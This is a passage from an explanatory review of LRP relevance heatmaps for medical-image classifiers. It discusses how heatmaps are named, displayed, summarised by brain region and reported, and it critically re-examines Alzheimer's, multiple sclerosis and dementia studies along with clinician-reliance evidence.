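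The choice of layer also affects what the analyst finds. In the skin classifier, the plaster appears as "yellow" in the first layer and as a colourful plaster in the last. Achtibat and colleagues recommend starting with the higher layers, whose patterns are more specific to a class, and working down. A finding that appears in only one layer deserves more caution than one the analyst can trace through several.

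### Who names the pattern

People named the channels in these studies by looking at example images, and Achtibat and colleagues describe their own names as subjective. For a photograph of a koala, several of the most relevant channels were localized to the animal's face, but they couldn't be named because their examples didn't reveal what each one detected. In a bird classifier, examples that showed only birds were too similar to tell what a channel detected. Adding everyday photographs made it clear that one channel responded to dots and another to red spots.

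Identifying what a channel detects from example images is harder with medical images. Brain scans all show the same organ, so the examples for a channel share almost all of their anatomy, whatever the channel detects. Tinauer and colleagues numbered their channels rather than naming them.

Experts may also disagree about what they see. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, asked four pathologists to label real and computer-generated images of tissue. The generated images came from a transformer and showed patterns that strongly activated one of its classes or reproduced its internal activations. The study did not use LRP. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

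| Images | Task | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real tissue | Nine tissue classes | 0.75 |
| Generated from a class score | Nine tissue classes | 0.31 |
| Generated from internal activations | Nine tissue classes | 0.58 |
| Generated from internal activations | Broad cancer groups | 0.82 |
| Generated from internal activations | Cancer subclasses | 0.11 |

CRP shows real images, so the first row is the closest comparison, and its result supports using real examples rather than synthetic ones. But 0.75 is probably optimistic for CRP, because the pathologists chose from a fixed list of classes, and naming an unknown pattern without a list is harder. The low agreement on subclasses also has a cause outside the network, since Gustav and colleagues found that experts disagreed about similar cancers on real images too. A study that names channels should at least have several experts name them independently,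 then test the names on new images.

A program can propose names instead. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of 989 terms that pathologists use for tissue, such as "necrosis". A model trained on images and text places slides and terms in a common space, and the method calculates how much each term contributes to a slide classifier's output. The method doesn't use LRP or assign names to channels.

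They scored the resulting descriptions for correctness and completeness, on a combined scale from 0 to 1, against reference texts that pathologists had checked for 11 disease classes. When the method rated every term by its similarity to the image, the score was 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. Many related terms, including wrong ones, resembled the same image. Keeping only the 25 most similar terms raised the score to 0.31. Selecting a few terms that together reconstructed the image's representation raised it to 0.47, or to 0.50 when the selection was applied to the whole slide at once.

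An automatic label that only resembles a channel's example images could be worthless, even if it sounds professional. The benchmark of Lazard and colleagues also rewards agreement with known pathology, so it tests plausibility. If a classifier relied on a staining artefact, a description that correctly named the artefact would score low.

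## Displaying, summarising and documenting a heatmap

LRP produces one relevance value for each pixel or voxel, and an analyst must turn these values into colours. The display settings can change what a clinician concludes from the same values.

### From relevance values to colours

The analyst first decides which class to explain. If the program explains whichever class the network predicted, a bright hippocampus indicates evidence of disease in one person and of health in another. Böhle and colleagues explained the Alzheimer's score for everyone, including healthy people, so all their maps can share one scale.

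Anyone displaying a heatmap also has to decide how to show negative values. In the three-pixel network, the basic rule gives relevances of 3, 2 and −3. A map of absolute values makes pixel 3 as bright as pixel 1, although pixel 3 counts against the class. A map of only positive values makes pixel 3 look irrelevant, and the visible relevance adds up to 5 although the score is 2. Using one colour for positive values and another for negative values, with a neutral tone at zero, keeps the two distinct. The limits of the scale then have to be symmetric around zero, because on a scale from −1 to 10 with the neutral tone in the middle, a relevance of zero would look negative.

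Smoothing replaces each value with an average of its neighbourhood to remove speckle. If two neighbouring pixels have relevances of 4 and −4, smoothing first gives 0 for both, but discarding the negative value before smoothing gives 2 for both. Smoothing also weakens small findings. A single voxel with a relevance of 27, averaged over blocks of 3 × 3 × 3, becomes 27 voxels with a relevance of 1 each, and a display threshold of 2 would hide them all.

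The colour limits matter most when a reader compares people. Plotting software often assigns the brightest colour to the highest value in each image. Here are three voxels from a patient and a healthy person, with invented numbers:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, relevance | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Healthy person, relevance | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Patient, percentage of own maximum | 100 | 40 | 10 |
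| Healthy person, percentage of own maximum | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy person, percentage of patient's maximum | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Scaling each heatmap to its own maximum makes a healthy person's scan look as heavily marked as a patient's, even when the healthy scan has only a tenth of the relevance. If both heatmaps use the same scale, the healthy one stays dark.

Böhle and colleagues set the limits of their colour scale using the average map of the Alzheimer's patients. In the group maps, values below that map's 50th percentile are black, values above its 99.5th percentile are white, and the colours in between run from red to yellow. For single patients, they raised the lower limit to the 90th percentile and made everything below it transparent, so that the scan shows through. The upper limit prevents a few extreme voxels from stretching the scale. If one voxel had a relevance of 100 and the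 rest at most 5, a scale ending at 100 would leave the rest almost black.

The percentiles have to come from a common reference. A program that computes the 90th percentile separately for each person colours about a tenth of the voxels in every scan, healthy or not, which brings back the original problem.

Heatmaps can share colour limits only if their values are comparable, so every backward pass has to start from the class score and not from 1. Different methods need different limits, and Böhle and colleagues set them separately for LRP and guided backpropagation. On a shared scale, the map of someone with a low disease score can look blank. A second panel, scaled to that person's own maximum and labelled as such, shows where the small amount of relevance lies.

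Most displays lay the colours over the scan. *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues, 2021) describes a web viewer for LRP maps of an Alzheimer's classifier. Sliders control the relevance threshold, the transparency of the overlay and the minimum cluster size, where a cluster is a group of adjacent voxels above the threshold. The voxels are 1.5 mm wide, so a minimum cluster size of 30 voxels hides clusters smaller than about 100 cubic millimetres. The viewer also plots the relevance in each slice, to help the user find the right slice, and shows the name of the anatomical region under the cursor.

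The sliders are useful for exploring a scan, but if a user adjusts them until only the hippocampus remains, the finding is partly a result of the chosen settings. Dyrba and colleagues applied the same threshold, 0.2, to patients and healthy people in their printed group maps. Printing the plain scan beside the overlay also helps, because the colours cover the tissue that a radiologist wants to inspect.

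### Relevance sum, density and gain

An atlas that assigns each voxel to a brain region lets the analyst replace millions of values with one number per region. Böhle and colleagues used three such numbers:

- The sum adds up the relevance of all voxels in the region.
- The density divides the sum by the number of voxels.
- The gain divides the sum by the average sum for the same region in healthy people.

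Two invented regions show how the ranking depends on the measure:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of voxels | 100 | 10 |
| Relevance sum | 20 | 5 |
| Average sum in healthy people | 16 | 1 |
| Density | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gain | 1.25 | 5 |

Region A has the larger sum, and region B has the higher density and gain. The sum measures how much of the score a region accounts for, but it favours large regions, as Böhle and colleagues found in their results. Density corrects for size and highlights small structures with concentrated relevance, but it can miss a small focus inside a large region. If ten of A's 100 voxels held all its relevance, those ten would have a density of 2, four times that of region B, while A as a whole would still have a density of 0.2.

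Gain corrects for relevance that the network assigns to a region in everyone, which makes up most of region A's relevance. However, gain is unstable when the healthy average is small. If the healthy average for region B were 0.1 instead of 1, its gain would jump from 5 to 50 with no change in the patient's relevance. Rules that produce negative relevance can even make the healthy average zero or negative, which leaves the ratio without a useful meaning.

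Böhle and colleagues saw this instability when they varied β, the weight of negative contributions in the alpha-beta rule. They compared the ten highest-ranked regions at five values of β between 0 and 1. The rankings by sum agreed best, followed by those by density. The rankings by gain changed considerably, especially between distant values of β. They suspect that the sparser maps at high β left healthy people with very low relevance, which inflated the ratio.

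Subtracting the healthy average instead of dividing by it avoids the small denominator. But in the example the difference is 4 for both regions, so it does not separate them, and like the sum it tends to favour large regions. A study that reports gain should therefore report the healthy averages with it and exclude regions whose healthy average is below a minimum fixed in advance.

All three measures depend on the atlas. Böhle and colleagues warn that its regions, which are defined on a reference brain, do not match each patient's anatomy perfectly, and that shrinkage probably makes the mismatch worse. Relevance at the edge of a shrunken hippocampus can therefore count towards a neighbouring region's total.

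### Averages over patients and over copies of one image

Averaging maps over patients requires aligned scans, and the average may not resemble any individual patient's map. If half the patients have a relevance of 10 in one lobe only and the other half have 10 in another lobe only, the average map shows 5 in both. In the Alzheimer's study, two patients with disease scores above 90% had their relevance mainly in different lobes.

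An average heatmap also depends on which people it includes. Böhle and colleagues made separate averages for correctly and wrongly classified people. Healthy people misclassified as patients had relevance in similar areas to the true patients, but less of it. A single average over everyone with the disease would have mixed detected and missed cases. The test data contained 172 scans of 60 people, so an average over scans also gives more weight to people with more scans.

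Another kind of average combines the heatmaps of many altered copies of one image, for example copies with slightly changed colours or added noise. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, analysed how many copies this takes. They considered changes that leave every structure in place, such as colour shifts in tissue images. The deviation from the average over all possible copies shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the deviation takes four times as many copies.

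To keep the deviation for one pixel below t with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

m = (range² / 2t²) · ln(2/δ)

copies, where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest relevance that the pixel can receive. With a starting value of 1 and β = 0, the range is 1. A deviation of at most 0.05 with 95% probability then takes 738 copies. A tolerance of 0.05 is far too coarse for one voxel among millions, but with β = 0 the relevance of a whole region also lies between 0 and 1, so the same number applies to a regional sum.

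For β above zero, the range in a network with n layers is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹. With β = 1 and six layers, this is 3,072, and the number of copies given by the formula rises more than nine million times. This is a worst case, and real maps may stabilise with far fewer copies. Binder and colleagues stress that the bound under the alpha-beta rule does not depend on the size of the network's weights, unlike the bounds for gradients and the epsilon rule.

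Using more colour-altered copies of an image makes the average heatmap more precise but not more faithful. The average describes the network's behaviour over all the copies, which may differ from its behaviour on the original image. It also hides whether relevance moves from place to place when the colours change slightly, so the results should also include the spread across copies.

### What happens when clinicians see heatmaps

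A well-drawn heatmap can still fail to help its reader. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested this using data from 2021, in which 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant received three examinations from a set of 21 and judged them first without help, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the classifier's diagnosis and percentage confidence. Rainey, Bond and colleagues deliberately used a poor classifier, which was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

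| Participants' accuracy | No AI | After the heatmap | After the AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Classifier correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Classifier wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the classifier was right, the heatmap alone did not improve accuracy. When the classifier was wrong, accuracy fell at both stages, and it fell further among students (from 59.0% to 49.4%) than among qualified radiographers (from 68.6% to 64.3%). In examinations that contained an abnormality, Rainey and colleagues found a statistically significant drop after the heatmap, which they report as 62.7% to 58.5% in their table and 65.9% to 57.6% in their text. The fixed order of the three stages and the use of phones and home computers limit the study, but it separates results for right and wrong AI answers, which is necessary for assessing reliance.

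*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning* reports a much better result.

In a 2026 study of lung cancer detection from CT images, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM heatmaps, then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. The comparison does not isolate the value of the explanation, because seeing the images a second time could account for part of the gain, and the heatmaps also showed where the model had found something.

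*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with SmoothGrad, a gradient map averaged over noisy copies of the image. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

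Explanations increased trust more often than they improved safety. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found an increase. Only six directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions, and two of those found that they did. In one of the other four, which used SHAP values and decision rules, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases even when the researchers had deliberately chosen misclassified ones. Ud Din and colleagues rate most of the 51 studies at high risk of bias, largely because their samples were small; 33 of them involved ten clinicians or fewer.

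Experience may partly protect readers from being misled by false AI marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI marks, which were annotations of suspected aneurysms rather than heatmaps. When the marks were false, the share of ratings that called a case unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each group contributed only 30 such ratings per condition.

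Very little of this evidence concerns LRP. Ud Din and colleagues count 101 uses of explanation methods, including 20 of Grad-CAM and two of LRP. Their count omits a study they describe elsewhere in the review. In that study, 118 people were randomly assigned to LRP, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) or counterfactual images (which show a change that would reverse the prediction). The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. In a study of prostate MRI, radiologists gave poor ratings to the maps from all the methods, including a Bayesian variant of LRP.

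None of the accuracy figures above comes from an LRP map. Grad-CAM highlights a few broad patches, while LRP produces a fine pattern of points, so results for one may not apply to the other. Some uses of medical AI have no evidence for any explanation method. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found none that tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or changed a decision because of them.

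### What to report with the map

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that regulators do not yet specify what evidence about explanations a developer must provide. For tissue images, they recommend reporting the propagation rules and a quantitative test of faithfulness. They also recommend showing at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together and describing where the two disagree. They group LRP with the gradient methods, so occlusion, which is perturbation-based, would be a suitable partner.

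Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in general. For an LRP map of a medical image, another team would need the following to reproduce it:

1. The trained weights, the preprocessing and the training run. In the study by Dyrba and colleagues, the correlation between relevance and hippocampal volume ranged from −0.44 to −0.88 over ten runs.
2. The class and the starting value: class score, probability, difference between scores, or 1.
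3. The rule and its parameters for every layer, the treatment of biases, any merging of layers, and the software version.
4. The treatment of negative values, any smoothing and its width, and the order of these steps.
5. The colour limits as relevance values, their origin, and whether they are the same for every image, along with the threshold, minimum cluster size and transparency.
6. For an average, the number of people, scans or altered copies, and the type of alteration.
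7. For a regional summary, the atlas, the formula and the healthy reference group.
8. The way the authors chose the cases and slices on display. Böhle and colleagues, for instance, picked the two patients whose regional densities differed most among those with a disease score above 90%.

Dyrba and colleagues come close to this standard. They report using the z-plus rule for the convolutional layers, the epsilon rule with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ for the fully connected layers, and version 1.0.9 of the LRP library iNNvestigate. They also explain that they subtracted from each voxel the grey-matter volume expected for a person's age, sex, head size and scanner strength. Readers need this detail to know that a zero in the input means the expected volume rather than an absence of tissue.

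The code for their viewer is also public. The raw relevance values are worth releasing with any published map, because readers cannot recover them from a colour scale that stops at the 99.5th percentile.

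## Reading heatmaps of brain scans

Neurologists already know where Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis damage the brain, so researchers could compare the first LRP maps of brain scans with the known damage. This makes the maps easier to check, but readers also know in advance what to look for. A map can also match the known damage because of how the scans are aligned, how large a region is, or because most studies train on the same data.

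### The first Alzheimer's study

Böhle and colleagues took their scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) and labeled them using the Clinical Dementia Rating. Healthy people had a rating of 0, which means no dementia, and patients had a rating above 0.5. Leaving out people with a rating of exactly 0.5 makes the task easier than diagnosis in a memory clinic.

The numbers of people and scans in the paper do not add up:

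| | Patients | Healthy people | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 163 | 121 | 797 |
| Validation | 18 | 18 | 100 |
| Test | 30 | 30 | 172 |
| Sum | 211 | 169 | 1,069 |
| Total stated in the paper | 193 | 151 | 969 |

In every column, the excess equals the size of the validation set, so the training figures probably include it. Dyrba and colleagues later listed the study with 211 patients and 169 controls. If the network also trained on the validation scans, its validation accuracy of 91.00% would be too high, but the test accuracy of 87.96% would still be valid. The test accuracy was measured on only 60 people, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way if each person counts as one observation.

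The paper's main claim is that LRP separates patients from healthy people better than guided backpropagation. The average LRP map showed much more relevance in patients than in healthy people, while the average guided backpropagation maps of the two groups looked similar. In some regions, including the white matter and cerebellum, the guided backpropagation values were higher in healthy people.

Much of this contrast follows from how LRP works. With β = 0, the relevance in a map adds up to the starting value, apart from what biases absorb. Böhle and colleagues report that the disease scores of healthy people typically lie between 0 and 0.5, so the starting value was evidently the probability. The total is therefore below 0.5 for correctly classified healthy people and above 0.5 for correctly classified patients, whichever regions the network used. A map that spread the probability evenly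 over the whole brain would separate the groups just as well.

Gradients have no such link to the score. If they were also computed from the probability, they would be largest when the network's prediction is least certain, which fits the finding that guided backpropagation gave its highest values for misclassified people. Guided backpropagation is also a weak baseline because its maps do not depend on the parameters of the network's higher layers, as Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) note in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 studies.

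The regional results are more informative because the total alone cannot produce them. The regions with the highest gain over healthy people were the transverse temporal gyrus, the hippocampus, the planum temporale and the amygdala. Böhle and colleagues conclude that the most discriminating features lie in the temporal lobe, in line with the literature. But Alzheimer's disease mainly kills cells in the inner part of that lobe, where the hippocampus and amygdala are. The other two regions lie on its upper surface and belong to the auditory system, so all four match the literature only if the temporal lobe is treated as a single region.

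Individual maps varied widely. Of the two patients contrasted in the previous section, patient B had most relevance in the hippocampus, the amygdala and neighbouring parts of the temporal lobe, while patient A had it mainly in the frontal lobe and the superior temporal gyrus. Böhle and colleagues suggest that such "fingerprints" could reflect subtypes or stages of the disease. Patient A's map could also be explained by a second disease that shrinks the frontal lobe, poor alignment with the reference brain, or randomness in the trained network. These two patients were the most dissimilar pair, so they don't show how much maps usually differ. Many participants had two or three scans, so it would have been useful to check whether a person's fingerprint stays the same from one scan to the next.

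### Hippocampal relevance and hippocampal volume

Böhle and colleagues tested whether relevance reflects anatomy by comparing it with hippocampal volume in correctly classified patients. For LRP at β = 0, the correlation was −0.560, so a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance. For guided backpropagation, it was 0.096, which is not significantly different from zero. The LRP correlation stayed almost the same at β = 0.25, then weakened to −0.525, −0.457 and finally −0.361 at β = 1. Hippocampal volume therefore accounts for about 31% of the variance in relevance at β = 0 and 13% at β = 1.

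They take this as evidence that low values of β are biologically more meaningful. The correlation could equally be a side effect of the maps being sparser at high β. A correlation used to guide the choice of β also can't count as independent support for the maps.

The severity of the disease could produce the correlation even if the network ignored the size of the hippocampus. Here are three invented patients whose hippocampus always receives 5% of the total relevance:

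| Patient | Hippocampal volume | Disease probability | Hippocampal relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 ml | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2.8 ml | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.4 ml | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Across the three patients, the correlation between hippocampal volume and hippocampal relevance is −1. Sicker patients have a smaller hippocampus, and the classifier also gives them a higher disease probability, which raises relevance everywhere. Dividing each patient's hippocampal relevance by their total relevance would reveal this general increase, because the hippocampus's share is 5% for all three.

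Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* and found that the network's output rose with the severity of dementia on three clinical scales.

Dyrba and colleagues provide a partial test by training a network on scans of 663 people from ADNI: 254 healthy people, 189 with Alzheimer's dementia and 220 with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline in memory that often precedes dementia. They grouped the patients with dementia and MCI into a single class. They then applied the network to three other samples, from a later phase of ADNI, the Australian AIBL study and the German DELCODE study.

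In DELCODE, hippocampal volume correlated with the relevance of the hippocampus (−0.87) and of the whole brain (−0.62). Part of the relationship is therefore general, as in the invented example, but the stronger correlation for the hippocampus suggests a local component too.

The −0.87 isn't directly comparable with the −0.560 of Böhle and colleagues, who included only correctly classified patients. DELCODE also contains healthy people and people with MCI, and a wider range of volumes and scores tends to raise a correlation. Dyrba and colleagues also measured volume and relevance inside the same atlas outline of the hippocampus, adding up the grey matter for one and the relevance map for the other. The grey-matter maps given to the network came from the same processing software as the volume measurements. If that software missed part of a hippocampus, the measured volume would fall and the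 network would receive an image with missing tissue, so the error itself could strengthen the correlation.

They also compared the network's accuracy with that of hippocampal volume alone. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person:

| Sample | People | Dementia, volume alone | Dementia, network | MCI, volume alone | MCI, network |
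|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI-3 | 575 | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| AIBL | 606 | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.741 | 0.763 |
| DELCODE | 474 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The network's AUC was never more than 0.023 higher than that of hippocampal volume. Dyrba and colleagues conclude that the network has limited value over traditional volume measurements for this task. We would expect similar AUCs if the network had learned something close to hippocampal volume, but other equally informative features could give the same result.

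### Why a relevant hippocampus does not prove that the network measures shrinkage

Böhle and colleagues' caution about shrinkage and shape also applies to other properties of the hippocampus, such as its brightness, texture and border sharpness.

Size is an even less obvious explanation because of how the scans were prepared. Böhle and colleagues aligned each scan to a reference brain by non-linear registration, which stretches and compresses the image locally until its structures match. This enlarges a shrunken hippocampus towards the standard size, so the network can't simply measure its volume. It may instead respond to differences that remain after registration, such as imperfect alignment at the edge or a different mixture of tissue and fluid in each voxel. Dyrba and colleagues also used modulation, which adjusts the voxel values for the expansion or shrinkage. Their network therefore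 had information about volume in every voxel, so we can't use a heatmap from one study to determine what the other study's network responded to.

Dyrba and colleagues moved a cube 30 mm wide through the scan of one healthy person and halved the grey-matter values inside it. The relevance rose most when the cube just touched an important region, so the largest increases formed a ring around that region. They infer that the network was more sensitive to thinning than to an even loss of tissue, but they stress that one person is not enough to establish this.

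Part of the fluid-filled lateral ventricle lies directly beside the hippocampus and widens as the brain shrinks. A network that detects this widening could place relevance along the shared border, and an atlas that fits imperfectly would count some of it towards the hippocampus. Klingenberg and colleagues describe such an error in a 67-year-old patient with greatly enlarged ventricles. The heatmap followed the border of his ventricles accurately, but the atlas assigned that relevance to the cingulate gyrus, where he appeared to have one of the highest values in the study. Someone reading only the regional table would have wrongly reported damage to the cingulate gyrus.

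### Why a false positive can look like a true one

Healthy people whom Böhle and colleagues' network misclassified as patients had heatmaps that resembled the patients' but were weaker, as expected of a faithful method. The network classifies someone as a patient because it detects features that it associates with patients, and LRP marks those features whether or not the person is ill. The maps have less total relevance because the network gave these people lower scores. Setting β = 0 also leaves out the evidence against the disease, so a doubtful case looks like a mild one.

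The multiple sclerosis study discussed below includes a similar case. The network misclassified a healthy person, and the main reason appears to be bright spots near the back of the ventricles, where patients often have lesions. The heatmap correctly located the cause of the error, but a physician would have seen a familiar sign of the disease in it and probably trusted the result more.

Some false positives may also occur because the label is wrong. In Dyrba and colleagues' training sample, scans showed elevated amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, in 77 of the 254 people labelled healthy. They showed no elevation in 28 of the 189 patients with dementia. A person labelled healthy who gets a high disease score could therefore have early disease. The heatmap can't distinguish this from a mistake by the classifier, but an amyloid scan might.

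The network of Böhle and colleagues was about 88% accurate, misclassifying roughly 20 of the 172 test scans. The average map of false positives comes from some of those 20 scans, and probably from even fewer people, so its resemblance to the map of true positives is only a rough finding.

### Lesions and other tissue in multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis allows a more direct comparison, because its lesions are visible and experts can outline them. Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019) studied 76 patients and 71 healthy people in *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*. They used FLAIR, a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fluid and makes lesions appear bright. Because the sample was small, they first trained the network to recognise Alzheimer's disease on 921 ADNI scans and then retrained it on multiple sclerosis.

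| Input and classifier | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion volume, simple classifier | 88.46% | 94.62% |
| FLAIR scan, network without pre-training | 71.23% | 85.46% |
| FLAIR scan, network with pre-training | 87.04% | 96.08% |
| FLAIR scan with lesions removed, pre-trained network | 70.15% | 90.92% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for patients and the accuracy for healthy people. The figures in the paper are consistent with a test set of 13 patients and 10 healthy people, so one more error lowers the score by 4 or 5 points. The small differences between the best rows mean little, but the gain from pre-training is large.

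Lesions received 5.15% of the positive relevance on average, about 13 times their 0.41% share of the volume in the training data. In patients alone, they received 9.71%. Eitel and colleagues conclude that the network used lesions as its primary source of information.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Even in patients, about 90% of the positive relevance lay outside the lesions, though some of it may have spilled over from the lesions' edges, since the voxels were 2 mm wide. The lesions also cluster in the white matter around the ventricles, so a network that relied on this area in everyone would give them a disproportionate share of the relevance without detecting any lesions. The healthy people did have positive relevance near the back of the ventricles, though less than the patients. Lesions near the front of the ventricles or away from them often received no relevance or negative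 relevance. Eitel and colleagues take this as a sign that the network learned to distinguish lesions by location. Healthy-looking white matter at the same distance from the ventricles would be a fairer baseline than total volume.

To find out what else the network could use, the researchers replaced the lesions with the average brightness of nearby white matter and retrained the network. It still reached an AUC of 90.92%. Relevance moved to the corpus callosum, the band of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, and to the fornix, which contains few lesions. Multiple sclerosis affects both, so the network may have detected damage that is hard to see on a conventional scan.

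Age could also explain the result, because the patients were five years older on average (43.3 against 38.2) and the brain changes with age. Another possible explanation is that replacing the lesions left traces in the scans. The median lesion volume was 5.10 ml in patients and 0.09 ml in healthy people, so the patients' scans contained far more artificially smooth tissue. Filling random patches the size of the patients' lesions in healthy people's scans would have tested this second explanation.

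Eitel and colleagues also report that gradient times input gave very similar maps, and they regard this as a sign of robustness. But the two methods were bound to agree closely. The study used the epsilon rule with ε = 0.001, which is almost the basic rule and therefore close to gradient times input, and the network's activation function, though smoother than a ReLU, behaves like one for positive sums.

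### What recurs across the studies

The hippocampus and amygdala had high relevance in all three Alzheimer's studies above. Dyrba and colleagues also found relevance in the thalamus, the middle temporal gyrus and the cingulate cortex, and their average maps looked much the same in the ADNI and DELCODE samples. Klingenberg and colleagues found the highest densities in the entorhinal area, the hippocampus and the amygdala, and strong relevance around the ventricles. The other relevant regions differed between studies, and the auditory regions that ranked high in the first study did not stand out in the later ones.

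Klingenberg and colleagues made their regional comparison more informative by including the motor cortex, which Alzheimer's disease affects late. It had one of the lowest densities. This is stronger evidence than another match with the hippocampus, because the density could easily have been high. Most matches are weaker evidence, because so much of the brain counts as plausible that a map has little chance of failing. Klingenberg and colleagues could cite earlier work linking the ventricles, the brainstem, the cortical folds and the white matter around the ventricles to the disease, and Böhle and colleagues could do the same for the frontal and parietal lobes.

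These matching findings are also less independent than they might seem from the number of papers. All three Alzheimer's networks were trained on ADNI, and the multiple sclerosis network's training began there too. Klingenberg and colleagues reused the architecture of Böhle and colleagues, and Dyrba and colleagues partly adapted theirs from it. All three studies used β = 0 in the convolutional layers. A network trained on ADNI also works on the Australian and German samples, but one trained on other people might rely on different regions.

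A 2023 study by Wang and colleagues compared heatmaps with a large meta-analysis of Alzheimer's imaging. According to its title, the heatmaps captured the patterns in the meta-analysis. This is a better standard than a list of regions chosen after seeing the map, but a meta-analysis shows where patients differ from healthy people on average. A network may use only some of those differences, so a faithful map may not match the meta-analysis closely, and a close match doesn't prove that a map is faithful. Klingenberg and colleagues cite the study for the observation that LRP maps are noisy and asymmetric. They attribute the asymmetry in their own maps to randomness in training, so higher relevance in the left hippocampus is not enough on its own to suggest one-sided disease.

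Heatmaps can also fail to explain a large and clinically important effect. Klingenberg and colleagues trained 50 networks using a dataset of 432 people balanced by age and sex. Average balanced accuracy was 87.58% for women and 79.05% for men, but the average heatmaps showed no clear difference that could explain the gap. Relevance density was higher in women in every region examined, which again reflects higher disease scores. It varied 10% to 30% more among men. The disease may take more varied forms in men, but less certain network outputs would also make the relevance totals vary more.

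### Frontotemporal dementia and mixed pathologies

More recent studies try to separate diseases that resemble each other, which is usually harder than distinguishing patients from healthy people. *Hybrid multimodal late fusion frameworks for bvFTD classification in imbalanced dementia datasets* (Ramedani, Terli and colleagues, 2026) combined ten cohorts with a total of 5,928 people: 3,415 healthy people, 2,276 with Alzheimer's disease and 237 with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal lobe and the front of the temporal lobe. One network analysed maps of grey matter, and another a table of regional brain volumes. The study used LRP with the epsilon rule to produce a separate relevance map for each diagnosis.

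Frontotemporal dementia, the rare disease, was the hardest to recognise. Its F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the patients and raises few false alarms, rose from 0.39 to 0.54 when Ramedani and colleagues added altered copies of the patients' scans, and to 0.66 when they combined both networks. One version of the combined method distinguished patients with frontotemporal dementia from healthy people with 95% accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure here because calling everyone healthy would already be right for about 93.5% of the people in these two groups.

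The larger sample depends less on ADNI, which supplied about a quarter of the participants, but it creates a new problem because the cohorts do not contain the same diagnoses. About 74% of the Alzheimer's patients came from cohorts without frontotemporal dementia, and just over half of the frontotemporal patients came from cohorts without Alzheimer's disease. A network could therefore do well by recognising the scanner or how the images were prepared, without detecting either disease. Relevance in the frontal lobe would fit the anatomy of frontotemporal dementia, but it would not rule this out, because scanners can also differ in contrast there. Testing the network on a cohort that contains both diseases and was not used in training would help show whether it detects the diseases or differences between cohorts.

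When networks are combined, a voxel map also explains less of the decision, because it covers only the part that came from the image and not the part that came from the table of regional volumes. One of the two combined methods passes both sets of features to a group of classifiers that includes decision trees, which the usual LRP rules don't cover. A patient's map could therefore highlight the temporal lobe even though the volume of the frontal lobe determined the diagnosis.

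Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, address the weakness of the labels by using labels from autopsies. Their networks use MRI scans taken during life, combined with clinical and genetic data, to predict six kinds of brain pathology: amyloid, tau, Lewy bodies, deposits of the protein TDP-43, amyloid in the blood vessels, and hippocampal sclerosis (a loss of cells in the hippocampus). Several of these often occur together. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite estimates that Lewy bodies, TDP-43 and vascular amyloid are each present in 30% to 80% of Alzheimer's cases.

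This overlap weakens the usual interpretation of heatmaps that highlight the hippocampus. Even if a network measures shrinkage there, the cause could be Alzheimer's disease, hippocampal sclerosis or both. Training on the single label "Alzheimer's disease" doesn't require the network to distinguish these causes, so its heatmap can't be relied on to distinguish them either.

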